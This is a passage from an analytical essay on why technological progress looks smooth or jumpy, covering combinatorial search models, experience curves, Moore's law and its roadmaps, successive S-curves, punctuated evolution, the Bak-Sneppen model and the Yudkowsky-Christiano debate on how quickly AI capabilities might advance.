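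With a single part, and new costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the arithmetic is short. If the current cost is $c$, a random new cost is lower with probability $c$, and a successful change cuts the cost to $c/2$ on average. With $t$ counting attempts,

$$\frac{dc}{dt}\approx-\,c\times\frac{c}{2}=-\frac{c^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so } c\propto\frac1t.$$

Each success reduces the cost by the same proportion, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. In the general case

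$$c\propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)},$$

where $\gamma$ describes how hard it is to find cheap versions of a part (the chance that a new version costs less than $c$ is proportional to $c^\gamma$). More connections mean slower progress, because a change has to turn out well for several parts at once. If $\gamma d=3$, each doubling of attempts cuts costs by about 20 percent. Studies of many industries report a similar cut for each doubling of cumulative production, which researchers often use as a stand-in for attempts.

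Costs in this model fall as a power of the number of attempts, so they fall exponentially over time only if attempts grow exponentially. If attempts grow 5 percent a year and $\gamma d=3$, costs fall by about 1.7 percent a year. For a single part, this is Kortum's result in different units. Performance per dollar is $1/c$, and the chance that it exceeds $x$ is the chance that $c$ is below $1/x$, which is proportional to $x^{-\gamma}$, a Pareto tail. Such a tail requires only that costs very close to zero be possible and that their probability follow a power law there. If costs have a floor, such as the price of raw materials, the tail ends and progress levels off.

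The design also affects whether progress is smooth. When some parts have more connections than others, the part that is hardest to improve sets the long-run pace. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven parts. In one of them, four parts tied for the slowest, so luck averaged out among them and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another a single part was slowest. Its cost came to dominate the total, which then barely moved for long periods before dropping in large steps. The same blind process can thus produce smooth change in one product and punctuated change in another. (The model keeps the connections between parts fixed, whereas real engineers often redesign a product to remove a bottleneck.)

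### Inventions that become ingredients

Jones's model needs exponential growth in the number of ingredients. Inventions can themselves become ingredients, so it seems possible that combination alone could supply that growth. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, examined what happens if it does. In the simplest version of their model, every set of $i$ existing items gives rise to a new item at rate $\alpha^i$, where $\alpha$ is small because large combinations are hard to make work. Adding up all the sets, $n$ items produce new ones at a total rate of

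$$(1+\alpha)^n-1.$$

Exponential growth requires a rate proportional to $n$, and the rate here eventually rises far faster than that. In the worked example, which starts with 10 items and sets $\alpha$ to 0.01, the number of items becomes infinite after an average of 241.73 units of time, with a standard deviation of 12.26. By the same formula, going from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 units and going from 100 to infinity takes only 47, so on an ordinary graph the curve looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises almost vertically.

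Steel and colleagues see a resemblance to human history, in which perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago became billions of products today. When they also let items disappear at a rate of 1 percent per unit of time, seven of ten simulated histories exploded and three died out. Early luck determined whether technology took off at all, and after about 100 items an explosion followed quickly.

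A related model produces a long but temporary stretch of nearly perfect exponential growth. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) models people modifying single items at a rate of 1 percent per step, with combinations of items extremely rare. The number of items grew exponentially until it reached about 17, near step 210, when combinations took over and growth became explosive. There was essentially no sign of this change in the earlier curve, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale does not show that exponential growth will continue.

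No real count can become infinite, so something must hold combination back. One possibility is that old inventions fall out of use. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, considered inventions that each combine $k$ earlier ones, with a chance of using an old invention that fades as a power $a$ of the number of inventions made since. The total $N$ then follows

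$$\frac{dN}{dt}\propto N^{k(1-a)}.$$

Growth is exponential only if $k(1-a)$ is exactly 1, for example when inventors combine pairs and $a$ is one half. If $k(1-a)$ is above 1, the total explodes, and if it is below 1, the total grows more slowly than any exponential. If inventions instead go out of date on a fixed scale, growth eventually becomes linear. Kurzweil's argument about tools has the same problem, because it gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale only if $\varphi=1$.

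The relation between the number of new American patents and the existing stock has changed over time. According to Solé and colleagues, the number of new patents rose in proportion to the stock during the industrial revolution, then only with about its square root, and from around 1980 faster than in proportion. Extrapolating the trend since 1980 gives an infinite number of patents in 2027, which mainly shows that the trend cannot continue. Solé and colleagues also caution that choosing which years to include in such a fit is hard.

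Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, avoid explosive growth by limiting how many combinations inventors can try. Each idea takes part in about one attempted combination per step, so $n$ ideas allow $n/2$ attempts, although the number of possible pairs is close to $n^2/2$. If each attempt succeeds with probability $P$, the stock of ideas grows at a rate of $\ln(1+P/2)$ per step, or 11.8 percent when $P$ is 0.25. Fields then differ because some products have more interactions among their parts or gain more from a given change in design, which could explain why measured rates range from 3 to 65 percent a year across 28 fields. But the growth is exponential because the model assumes that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of ideas. Weitzman held that the ultimate constraint on growth is the capacity to turn possible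 ideas into usable ones, which suggests why there would be some limit, but not why this capacity would grow in exact proportion to the ideas.

### How well the assumptions hold

Independent draws from a fixed distribution do not match real records. In the nine fields that Yin and Wang studied, records accumulate faster than $\ln n$. The clustering they found does not fit this model either, because under it, having already waited a long time for a record does not make a long further wait more likely. The women's pole vault is an extreme case. *On the records* (2017) reports 55 record-breaking performances in the event, 48 of them by four athletes. It would take about $4\times10^{23}$ independent draws to produce 55 records on average. Evidently an athlete who has just set a record is far more likely than a random competitor to set the next one, and the same may be true of a research team with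 a new design.

Another form of blind search starts from the best existing design, as people usually do. Suppose that every attempt is a random change to that design and has a constant chance of improving it by some percentage. If a laboratory makes 100 attempts a year, one in a hundred works, and a success brings a log gain of 0.025 on average, then performance grows by 2.5 percent a year forever with no increase in effort. In this model, blind search would produce exponential growth by itself. However, the number of records would rise in proportion to $n$, and Yin and Wang found that it rises more slowly in all nine fields. Their own model mixes small refinements with occasional fresh starts. Real search seems to lie between the two extremes. Building on earlier success helps, but improvements still become harder to find, so a constant effort would eventually yield fewer of them.

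Jones's recipes cannot be fully independent either, because two recipes that share most of their ingredients tend to perform alike. He acknowledges this and expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly as recipes become less similar. A simple case suggests that it may hold even when the correlation is strong. If each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of quality, whatever else is in the recipe, then the best recipe contains every helpful ingredient and no harmful ones, and its quality still grows roughly in proportion to $N$.

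The number of combinations is a more serious difficulty. A hundred ingredients make about $10^{30}$ recipes, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need thousands of times the age of the universe to finish. Jones replies that people can reject most combinations at a glance, because most are like chicken ice cream, as the economist George Akerlof supposedly remarked. Jones adds that chess grandmasters also find good moves among huge numbers of possibilities, and that research teams have grown larger, which may help them evaluate more complicated recipes.

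These replies are reasonable, but they give up much of the claim that the search is blind. A grandmaster does not sample moves at random, and a cook rejects chicken ice cream because of what cooks know about chicken. In the simple case above, a researcher who knows that the ingredients do not interact could find the best recipe with $N$ separate tests instead of $2^N$. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) compared the combinations of technology codes in American patents with all possible combinations and found that only a small subset had become inventions. That could reflect good judgment, limited time, or both, so patent data do not settle how inventors choose.

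It is also unclear whether the number of ingredients grows exponentially. The same work found that new technology codes now appear more slowly than they used to, even as inventors keep finding new ways to combine the old ones. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the number of American patents has grown exponentially while the number of distinct codes has grown only linearly. If the codes are the ingredients, then $N$ grows linearly, $2^N$ grows only exponentially, and thin tails give linear progress. Exponential progress would then require Kortum's Pareto tail after all. But the codes are broad categories, so they probably miss most of what inventors reuse. Jones lets every new idea serve as an ingredient for later ones, and by that count the number of ingredients may well have grown exponentially.

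Even if all of this is settled in the models' favor, they mostly turn exponential growth in one quantity into exponential growth in another. Kortum's model requires exponentially more draws, Jones's exponentially more ingredients, and McNerney and colleagues' exponentially more attempts. With the same number of draws every year, Kortum's frontier grows only as $t^{1/b}$. At $b=2$, its growth rate would be 1 percent a year after 50 years of search and half a percent after 100, so the curve would steadily flatten on a logarithmic scale. In Kortum's and Jones's models, the exponential input comes from a growing population with a constant share of people in research, so the slope of the curve depends on how many people are searching as well as on what there is to find.

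## The view that growing effort and planning make the trend smooth

A third view is that the trend is smooth mainly because inputs grow, which is an assumption of the search models. Companies produce more each year, pay for more research, and agree on when each advance should be ready. Individual discoveries may still be accidents, but they mostly affect who solves a problem and how, and have much less effect on when the industry reaches a given level of performance.

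### Costs that fall with production

Research on how costs fall with cumulative production goes back to Wright's 1936 study of airplanes. If $Z$ is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, then unit cost follows $c \propto Z^{-w}$, the same kind of power law as in McNerney and colleagues' model. Suppose that yearly production grows exponentially at rate $g$ from $q_0$. Then

$$Z_t=\int_{-\infty}^{t} q_0e^{gs}\,ds=\frac{q_0}{g}e^{gt}, \qquad c_t\propto e^{-wgt}.$$

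The total grows at the same rate as yearly production, so cost falls exponentially over time at rate $wg$. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the relation is now called Sahal's identity.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked the identity on 51 products. Cumulative production of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years, and each doubling cut costs by 23 percent. The table compares the rate the identity gives with the measured rate. All rates are log changes per year.

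| Product | Growth of cumulative production | Exponent $w$ | Predicted fall in cost | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.318 | 0.380 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Transistors | 0.582 | 0.849 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.634 | 0.680 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Laser diodes | 0.824 | 0.270 | 0.222 | 0.293 |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

The match is looser for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production was the most erratic. Perhaps surges in production did not cut costs right away. The looser match could also be due to chance, since there are at most 19 years of data on each technology.

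Cumulative production is also much steadier than yearly production, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. For black-and-white televisions, growth in yearly production varied by 37 percentage points, while growth in the total varied by only 9. So this looks like a good explanation of both smoothness and exponential growth.

It is weaker than it looks. Any two quantities that both change exponentially will have a power-law relation, whether or not one causes the other, and falling prices can also raise production. Suppose a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by $\varepsilon$ percent, and demand also grows at a rate $n$ for unrelated reasons. Then

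$$g=n+\varepsilon wg, \qquad g=\frac{n}{1-\varepsilon w}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the figures for solar panels imply that $n$ was about 0.20 a year, so most of the growth in production came from outside the loop. Without outside growth, the loop produces exponential growth only if $\varepsilon w$ is exactly 1. Kurzweil's argument about tools had the same problem with $\varphi$.

Steady production also doesn't remove the yearly noise in costs. The log cost of solar panels fell by 0.121 in an average year, but the yearly change had a standard deviation of 0.153. Lafond and colleagues found that allowing for production reduces this standard deviation only to 0.145. For memory chips, it falls from 0.383 to 0.380. Growing production might explain the slope of these curves, but something else causes most of the year-to-year variation.

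### More research for the same growth

Research effort can be measured more directly for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 percent a year, measured logarithmically. By this estimate, each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to growth in 2014 as in 1971.

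The factor ranges from 8 with the narrowest definition of the industry's relevant research to 26 with the broadest. Intel's research rose 347-fold, but that figure is misleading because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

What would have happened without the extra researchers? Let $A$ be the number of transistors per chip and $S$ the research effort, and suppose that progress gets harder as a power of the level already reached:

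$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\alpha S A^{-\beta}.$$

If $S$ grows at rate $g_S$, then $A$ settles into exponential growth at rate $g_S/\beta$. $S$ rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year, so growth in $A$ of 35 percent a year implies that $\beta$ is about 0.19. Sustaining that rate took about 14 percent more researchers for each doubling of $A$. If research had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that $A$ would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of 21, and its growth would have slowed to 9 percent a year.

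This view has an advantage over Kurzweil's argument because it doesn't require any parameter to take an exact value. His exponent $\varphi$ corresponds to $1-\beta$ here, or 0.81, which would give slower than exponential growth if effort stayed constant. When effort grows exponentially, any positive $\beta$ gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the steadiness of the line then depends on how steadily effort grows, which needs its own explanation.

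Exponential growth in effort does not always raise the growth rate, or even produce exponential growth. Research on the seed efficiency of corn rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, with no matching acceleration in yields. Life expectancy in the United States has risen linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity for cancer and heart disease.

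### A forecast that became a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip and extended the line ten years ahead. The graph had five points, according to Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006). Moore predicted that the number would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975, which proved quite accurate. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes the revised forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy that drove the industry.

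A forecast can be self-fulfilling in the chip industry because no company makes a chip alone. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that different firms supply the tools and materials for each manufacturing step, and a change to one step affects those before and after it. Firms must therefore plan long before the chips exist, often without knowing what the others are doing. A common target lets them aim for the same generation of chips. Intel had particular reason to promote such a target because it relied on other companies for equipment. Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) credits Moore and his associates with establishing the national and international roadmaps, which set the direction and timing of the industry's research.

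A schedule can smooth progress by speeding up late steps and holding back early ones. A step that falls behind could delay everyone, so companies have reason to move engineers and money to it. When a step is ready early, its supplier gains little until the rest of the factory can use it. A lucky breakthrough two years ahead of schedule may therefore sit unused for two years and never appear as a jump in the trend. Shah and colleagues' argument about bottlenecks lacked this kind of planning.

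Accidents can still affect the trend despite planning. In 1975 Moore expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to keep chip density doubling yearly until about 1980, when growth would slow. These memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and as Mollick recounts, the slowdown began almost at once, though at the rate Moore had predicted. Mollick also shows that people kept revising the law to suit the industry, changing both the doubling time and the type of chip on the graph. Some of its apparent accuracy therefore comes from changing the prediction to fit progress that was happening anyway.

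A shared target is also not enough to explain the trend. Carmakers could not build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of gasoline just by agreeing to do so. Chipmakers had a physical way to keep improving their product. Chips consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and shrinking each part by 30 percent in both directions roughly halves its area. For about three decades, engineers could do this without increasing the power per unit of area, so smaller transistors were also faster.

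Even that explains only growth in the chip. A computer also needs memory, communication and cooling that keep up, and software that can use the extra power. When heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the early 2000s, manufacturers put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can run in parallel. Revenue also has to keep up with the cost of a chip factory, which has doubled about every four years. For factories to take a constant share of revenue, it must grow by about 19 percent a year. New users help supply this growth at first, because each one shows the technology to others.

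Sustained exponential growth therefore needs chips, whole systems and markets to grow together, since any of them could hold back the rest. This is a better explanation than a self-fulfilling prophecy alone, but it mostly lists the conditions that growth requires. It doesn't explain why physical improvements could continue for so long, and it attributes the market's exponential growth to the spread of adoption, which has to end when nearly everyone has a computer.

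Roadmaps also came too late to explain how the trend began. Moore's points were already close to a straight line in 1965, before anyone could have aimed at it, and the first national roadmap dates from the 1990s. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* adds that solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also improved exponentially, and argues that Soviet engineers completely cut off from the West would have reduced costs exponentially too, perhaps at a different pace. Planning did not start the trend, but it probably helped keep it going and may have made it steadier.

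### Successive S-curves

Individual technologies eventually stop improving. Processor clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, then leveled off near 3.5 gigahertz. They followed an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. The usual reply is that a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, so the overall trend keeps rising.

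It is possible to say exactly when this works. Suppose that each technology follows an S-curve with early growth rate $a$, that a new one comes every $T$ years, and that its ceiling is $R$ times the last one's. The total is

$$y(t)=\sum_i \frac{R^i}{1+e^{-a(t-iT)}}, \qquad y(t+T)=R\,y(t).$$

Shifting each curve $T$ years later and multiplying it by $R$ gives the next curve. The total therefore grows by a factor of $R$ every $T$ years, and its logarithm rises by an average of $(\ln R)/T$ a year. Each new technology starts far below the total, so it can overtake only if $a$ exceeds this average.

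If a new technology arrives every ten years with ten times the ceiling of the last, the total grows by an average of 26 percent a year. When each technology takes about nine years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, the curves overlap so much that the total stays within about 8 percent of a perfect exponential. When the climb takes two years, nearly nine-tenths of each decade's growth on a log scale comes in three years, so the total rises in steps, with the same average growth rate.

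The intervals don't have to be equal, but a longer wait must be followed by a larger rise in the ceiling. After 20 years, the next ceiling would have to be a hundred times higher. Companies can influence the timing by starting on a successor before the current technology levels off, but they can't choose its ceiling, which depends on physical limits. The trend is exponential only because the ceilings are assumed to rise in this way.

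The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, also doubts that the timing is regular. New innovations can start spreading before earlier ones finish, and some spread much faster than others. Mobile phones and the web appeared at about the same time, but in most countries phones spread much more quickly because they were cheaper and easier to use. Heylighen expects this to produce almost random-looking fluctuations around a rising trend. Smoothness would then depend on many overlapping curves, as in the averaging view.

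The physicist Theodore Modis makes a more basic objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argues that apparent exponentials in natural growth are S-curves that have not yet leveled off. Successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The smaller curves get larger and longer until the middle of the large curve, then smaller and shorter. For example, if product generations last only 41 percent as long as they did at their longest, the whole process should be about 80 percent complete.

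Exponentials and S-curves are hard to tell apart early on. An exponential fits cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does. When growth has reached a fraction $p$ of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction $p/(1-p)$. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the difference is only 1 percent. Yet a technology that doubles every two years would go from there to half its ceiling in about 13 years, and its growth rate would by then have halved.

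Modis is surely right that no physical quantity can grow forever, but the ceiling is hard to predict, as his own forecasts show. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33 percent of the population, and transistor counts to rise less than eightfold from their level around 2012. Both went well past those limits. So the sum of the S-curves must level off eventually, but we can infer little from that about the next decade.

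### Evolution without a planner

Evolution does not plan ahead, so if planning makes technological progress smooth, evolution should be less regular, and comparing the two gives little support to forecasts of either. Natural selection does have a partial equivalent to moving engineers to the part that lags, because it acts most strongly on traits that currently limit survival and reproduction. But it does not act on limits that have not yet arrived, and nothing delays a useful mutation until the rest of the body is ready.

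But coordination doesn't always require a plan. Heylighen describes how people can coordinate by changing something they share, as when Wikipedia editors who never meet improve the same article. Populations of organisms also change their environment, which affects later generations. This might let evolution build on earlier results, but it doesn't set a schedule, and evolution has no equivalent of research budgets that grow by 7 percent a year for decades.

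In technology, steering and averaging can produce equally smooth curves, but they differ in what happens after a lucky year. Let $x_t$ be the gap between the logarithm of performance and its target, and suppose that the industry closes a fraction $k$ of the gap each year:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-k)x_t+\epsilon_t.$$

Under pure averaging, $k$ is 0 and luck accumulates. If yearly luck has a standard deviation of 0.10, performance after 25 years will typically be above or below the line by a factor of about 1.65. If $k$ is one half, it will typically stay within about 12 percent of the line. Steering also means that good years tend to be followed by worse ones. The correlation between successive growth rates is $-k/2$, or −0.25 when $k$ is one half. The rising difficulty of research would also pull growth back, but the figures for Moore's law imply a correlation of only about −0.03 from this effect.

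The price data show no clear sign of steering. After allowing for production, the estimates of Lafond and colleagues imply a correlation of −0.14 for transistors and +0.11 for memory chips. There are fewer than 40 years of data on each, so neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Measurement errors can also create a negative correlation, because an overestimate one year makes the next year's growth look too low. Prices are also an imperfect test, because the industry's main targets were for the chips themselves, not their prices.

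Shocks seem to last across technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which nothing pulls costs back to a fixed line, and found that the model described forecast errors well. Many of these technologies are chemicals with no industry-wide roadmap, so this does not rule out that planning keeps semiconductors on trend. A sharper test would examine how companies respond when they fall behind. If planning keeps progress on trend, research spending on a delayed step should rise before progress recovers, and chip density should have followed its trend more closely once the roadmaps began.

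## The view that technology, like evolution, advances in jumps

Averaging, blind search and planning all explain why growth is smooth. A fourth view denies that it is smooth, and holds that accidents produce long quiet periods broken by short bursts, that the history of life shows this, and that technology follows the same pattern.

### Species that appear suddenly

Darwin expected fossils to form long chains of intermediates, and he blamed the missing links on an incomplete fossil record. Eldredge and Gould, in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), argued that many of the breaks between forms are real. They started from a theory of how species form that most biologists already accepted. In this theory, a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its species' range, adapts quickly to local conditions, and becomes a new species once it can no longer interbreed with the main population, which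 hardly changes in the meantime. If the new species later spreads into the main population's territory, the rocks there will contain one form and then the other, with nothing in between. The break marks the new species' arrival from elsewhere, and the area where it evolved is so small that geologists will rarely find it.

Gould's fossil snails from Bermuda fit this account. One population evolved separately around St. George's Island, then replaced the widespread form after that form died out.

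The change is quick only by geological standards. Newman, in *Simple models of evolution and extinction*, puts the average lifetime of a species at about 10 million years, and fossil databases usually date specimens to intervals of about 7 million years. If a species took 50,000 years to form, that would be half a percent of the average lifetime. The change in any single generation would be too small to notice, so the theory doesn't require giant mutations.

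Eldredge and Gould admitted that their picture of evolution was as preconceived as Darwin's, and that fossils alone could not decide between the two. Their mechanism has since met more resistance than the pattern they described. In *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis*, the evolutionary biologist Coyne (2021) calls the mechanism "effectively dead". In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution*, Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues recommend a separate name, punctuated evolution, for the step-like pattern, whatever its cause. How much evolution happens in bursts also depends on what one measures. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a new model in which very little of the evolution of squid and their relatives was gradual, while *Evolution and extinction can occur rapidly* cites an estimate that only 22 percent of differences in DNA arose in bursts as species formed.

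Bursts may not require isolation. Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, showed mathematically that a large population with rare mutations stays the same most of the time and changes quickly when a beneficial mutation spreads. For example, in a population of a million, a mutation that gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring needs about $2\ln(10^6)/0.01$, or 2,800, generations to take over. If such a mutation becomes established only once in 100,000 generations, the population is in transition less than 3 percent of the time.

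One of Kortum's technologies behaves in much the same way, with a record every 20 years and no progress in between. So there is little reason to dispute that a single lineage or technology can advance in jumps. The disagreement is about whether the total still advances in jumps when we add up many lineages or technologies.

### From species to machines

The economic historian Joel Mokyr applied the idea to technology in *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990). He distinguished macroinventions, which are radical ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small steps that refine techniques already in use and make them cheaper. He compared macroinventions to new species. They depend heavily on luck and inspiration, while microinventions respond to ordinary incentives. Both are needed because refinement alone eventually runs into diminishing returns, and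 a radical idea is usually of little use until people have refined it.

Mokyr also thought that microinventions account for most gains in productivity. If he was right, major ideas can arrive in jumps while productivity still rises fairly smoothly on a log scale, because a macroinvention starts at a low level of performance and most of the improvement comes later.

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), the management researchers Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman described a repeating cycle in the American cement, glass and minicomputer industries. A breakthrough sharply improves performance or cost, rival versions of it compete, one becomes the standard, and companies then make small improvements until the next breakthrough. The winning version was rarely the original, and it usually performed worse than the best available. The study is good evidence about what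 follows a breakthrough, but weaker evidence that technology generally advances in jumps, because Anderson and Tushman looked for large improvements to define their cycles.

Researchers have since found bursts in tumors, ecosystems, languages and technologies. Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues collect examples in *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution*, and argue that abrupt change at one scale can emerge from gradual change at another. In the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, the number of kinds of marine animals fell some 60,000 years before the ecosystem lost its stability. One of their technological examples is the cornet, a brass instrument whose family tree has two main eras, each with its own type of valve, and a surge of new designs around 1900. In the family tree of programming languages, a few languages, such as Algol 60 and C, had unusually many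 descendants, and new technology such as the microprocessor helped set off the bursts.

These family trees record changes in design, not performance. If ten new cornets appeared in one year, the tree would show a burst of variety even if none of them played better than the one before. Such bursts therefore don't contradict a smooth price curve.

Eldredge and Gould's mechanism does have a close parallel in markets. A device can improve for years in a niche, then suddenly displace the industry leader. But a sudden change of leader need not cause a jump in performance. If the old technology improves at rate $a$ and the new one at a faster rate $b$, the frontier is

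$$y(t)=\max\left(e^{at},\,c\,e^{bt}\right),$$

where $c$ is the new technology's starting level relative to the old one's. The two are equal at the moment when the lead changes hands. The curve gets steeper there, but it doesn't jump.

It can jump if something delays the switch. The model in *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* contains such a delay. The chance that an individual inherits a trait $z$ is proportional to $e^{\beta z}\rho^J$, where $e^{\beta z}$ is the trait's fitness, $\rho$ is the share of the population that already has it, and $J$ measures how much commonness helps. When $J$ is 1, individuals copy a trait in proportion to its share. When $J$ is higher, common traits have an extra advantage. A new variant in a population of $N$ starts with a share of $1/N$, and it can be expected to leave at least one copy of itself only if

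$$e^{\beta\Delta z}\ge N^{J-1}, \qquad \Delta z\ge\frac{J-1}{\beta}\ln N.$$

With $J=1.2$, the newcomer must be about four times as fit as the established trait in a population of 1,000, 16 times as fit in a population of a million, but only 2.5 times as fit in an isolated group of 100.

People choosing a file format or a type of plug face a similar problem, because a standard is more useful when more people use it. Small improvements therefore fail to catch on, and the standard changes only when something much better comes along. In a niche, a smaller improvement can succeed, as it can in an isolated population of a species. However, it is adoption that jumps, and the best device available could have improved steadily.

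### Accidents that set off other accidents

The averaging view assumes that accidents are mostly separate. The physicists Per Bak and Kim Sneppen built a simple model of evolution in which accidents are linked. *Self-Organization of Complex Systems*, by Paczuski and Bak, describes it as a circle of species, each with a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, the species with the lowest fitness dies out and a new species with a random fitness replaces it. Its two neighbors also get new random values, because they depended on the species that died out. A neighbor's fitness may drop from 0.95 to 0.1.

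The early steps mostly clear away low values. After a long time, nearly every species lies above a threshold. Paczuski, Maslov and Bak estimate this threshold at 0.667 in *Avalanche Dynamics in Evolution, Growth, and Depinning Models*. An average of two of the three new values in each step then fall below the threshold. Each step also removes an average of two low values, the lowest one and one of its neighbors. The disturbance can therefore just sustain itself, and it can die out at any point or continue for a very long time.

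An avalanche is a run of steps that begins when a value falls below the threshold and ends when all values are above it again. Only about 4 percent of avalanches end after one step, since all three new values must then land in the top third of the range. According to *Self-Organization and Complex Networks* (2008), the probability of an avalanche of size $s$ follows

$$P(s)\propto s^{-1.07}.$$

The chance that an avalanche exceeds a given size then falls with a tail exponent of only 0.07, and averaging fails completely when that exponent is below 1. About 85 percent of the avalanches that reach any large size grow to more than ten times that size, until the number of species limits how large they can get.

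Every random draw in the model is independent and lies between 0 and 1, so no single accident is large. Avalanches become large because one replacement leads to another. The model is a counterexample to the idea that enough small accidents must add up to something steady.

The model is less helpful for explaining technological curves. Exactly three species get new values at every step, so if each step takes the same time, the total rate of change is constant. Paczuski and Bak find the stops and bursts in the history of any one species. The whole system changes in bursts only if the steps within an avalanche take much less time than the waits between avalanches. That assumption is natural if fitness represents a barrier to change, since low barriers are easier to cross.

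Once the threshold has formed, average fitness stays near 0.83 forever, so the model also produces no long-run progress. It can produce change in jumps, but the puzzle about technology is a long-run trend with little sign of jumps.

Newman raises two objections from biology. The slope of the avalanche distribution is near −1, and no version of the model gets steeper than −1.5, while the sizes of fossil extinctions suggest a slope of about −2. Paleontologists also attribute most mass extinctions to outside causes such as falling sea levels and impacts from space. In Newman's own model, species don't interact. Each has a random tolerance for stress, and when a random shock exceeds it, the species dies out and a new one replaces it. A few species also change their tolerance at random. For many kinds of shock, this model gives a slope of about −2.

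That slope corresponds to a tail exponent of 1, at which fluctuations average out, but extremely slowly. Newman's model therefore supports much of the case for jumps without avalanches. Species that never affect one another can still go extinct together if the same shock hits them.

Technology has interacting parts, but engineers can reject a change that makes neighboring parts worse, as the designer does in McNerney and colleagues' model. The Bak-Sneppen model has no such test. An avalanche in technology would require either that every change in it pass this test or that companies fail to see the consequences in time.

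### The argument from human origins

The most disputed example of an evolutionary jump is our own species. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very suddenly, used it in a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor about seven million years ago, and since then humans have developed language, mathematics and spacecraft while chimpanzees have not. Those seven million years are 1.4 percent of the time since animals diversified in the Cambrian. The essayist Scott Alexander notes in his review of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to nuclear weapons.

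Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in design can bring a vast gain in ability. Natural selection cannot have added very many genes in the time available, and it never trained anyone in metallurgy or nuclear physics. A brain that evolved for chipping stone and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for both. The decisive changes may have been very small. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues mention a single amino acid, in a protein involved in building the outer layer of the brain, that differs between modern humans and Neanderthals and might account for part of the difference in culture. (This is speculative, and one protein can hardly explain the whole gap.)

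Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for producing technology, and the abilities that later made humans so powerful did little for survival or reproduction. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating knowledge could therefore have gone unused for a long time. Once those changes began to help individuals reproduce, they spread quickly. His general principle is that a process changes continuously on the measure it optimizes but can change very rapidly on others. AI developers want useful systems and will look for simple improvements all along, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. Alexander compares the human case to a company that improved its products for years but neglected to set up a sales department until later.

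The principle also helps explain the price of computing, since buyers have rewarded lower prices for decades. It implies that jumps should be more common in properties that nobody has been trying to improve.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced humans with a design close to that of chimpanzees, so some small design changes must open up many abilities at once. Developers could find such a change too. Christiano's principle does not rule this out, since it concerns how early a process would find the change, not how large the gain would be.

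Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, divided Christiano's reply into two claims. The first, which he gave a 50 percent chance of being true, is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at culture. The second, which he gave 30 percent, is that people will keep finding and using comparable changes in their AI systems. If the reply needs both claims and they are independent, it has only a 15 percent chance of being right. But Ngo thought the reasoning was too speculative to rely much on such a calculation. He called the reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly toward expecting abrupt progress.

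One of his doubts is that culture may be nearly useless until other skills reach a certain level. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill passes through an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

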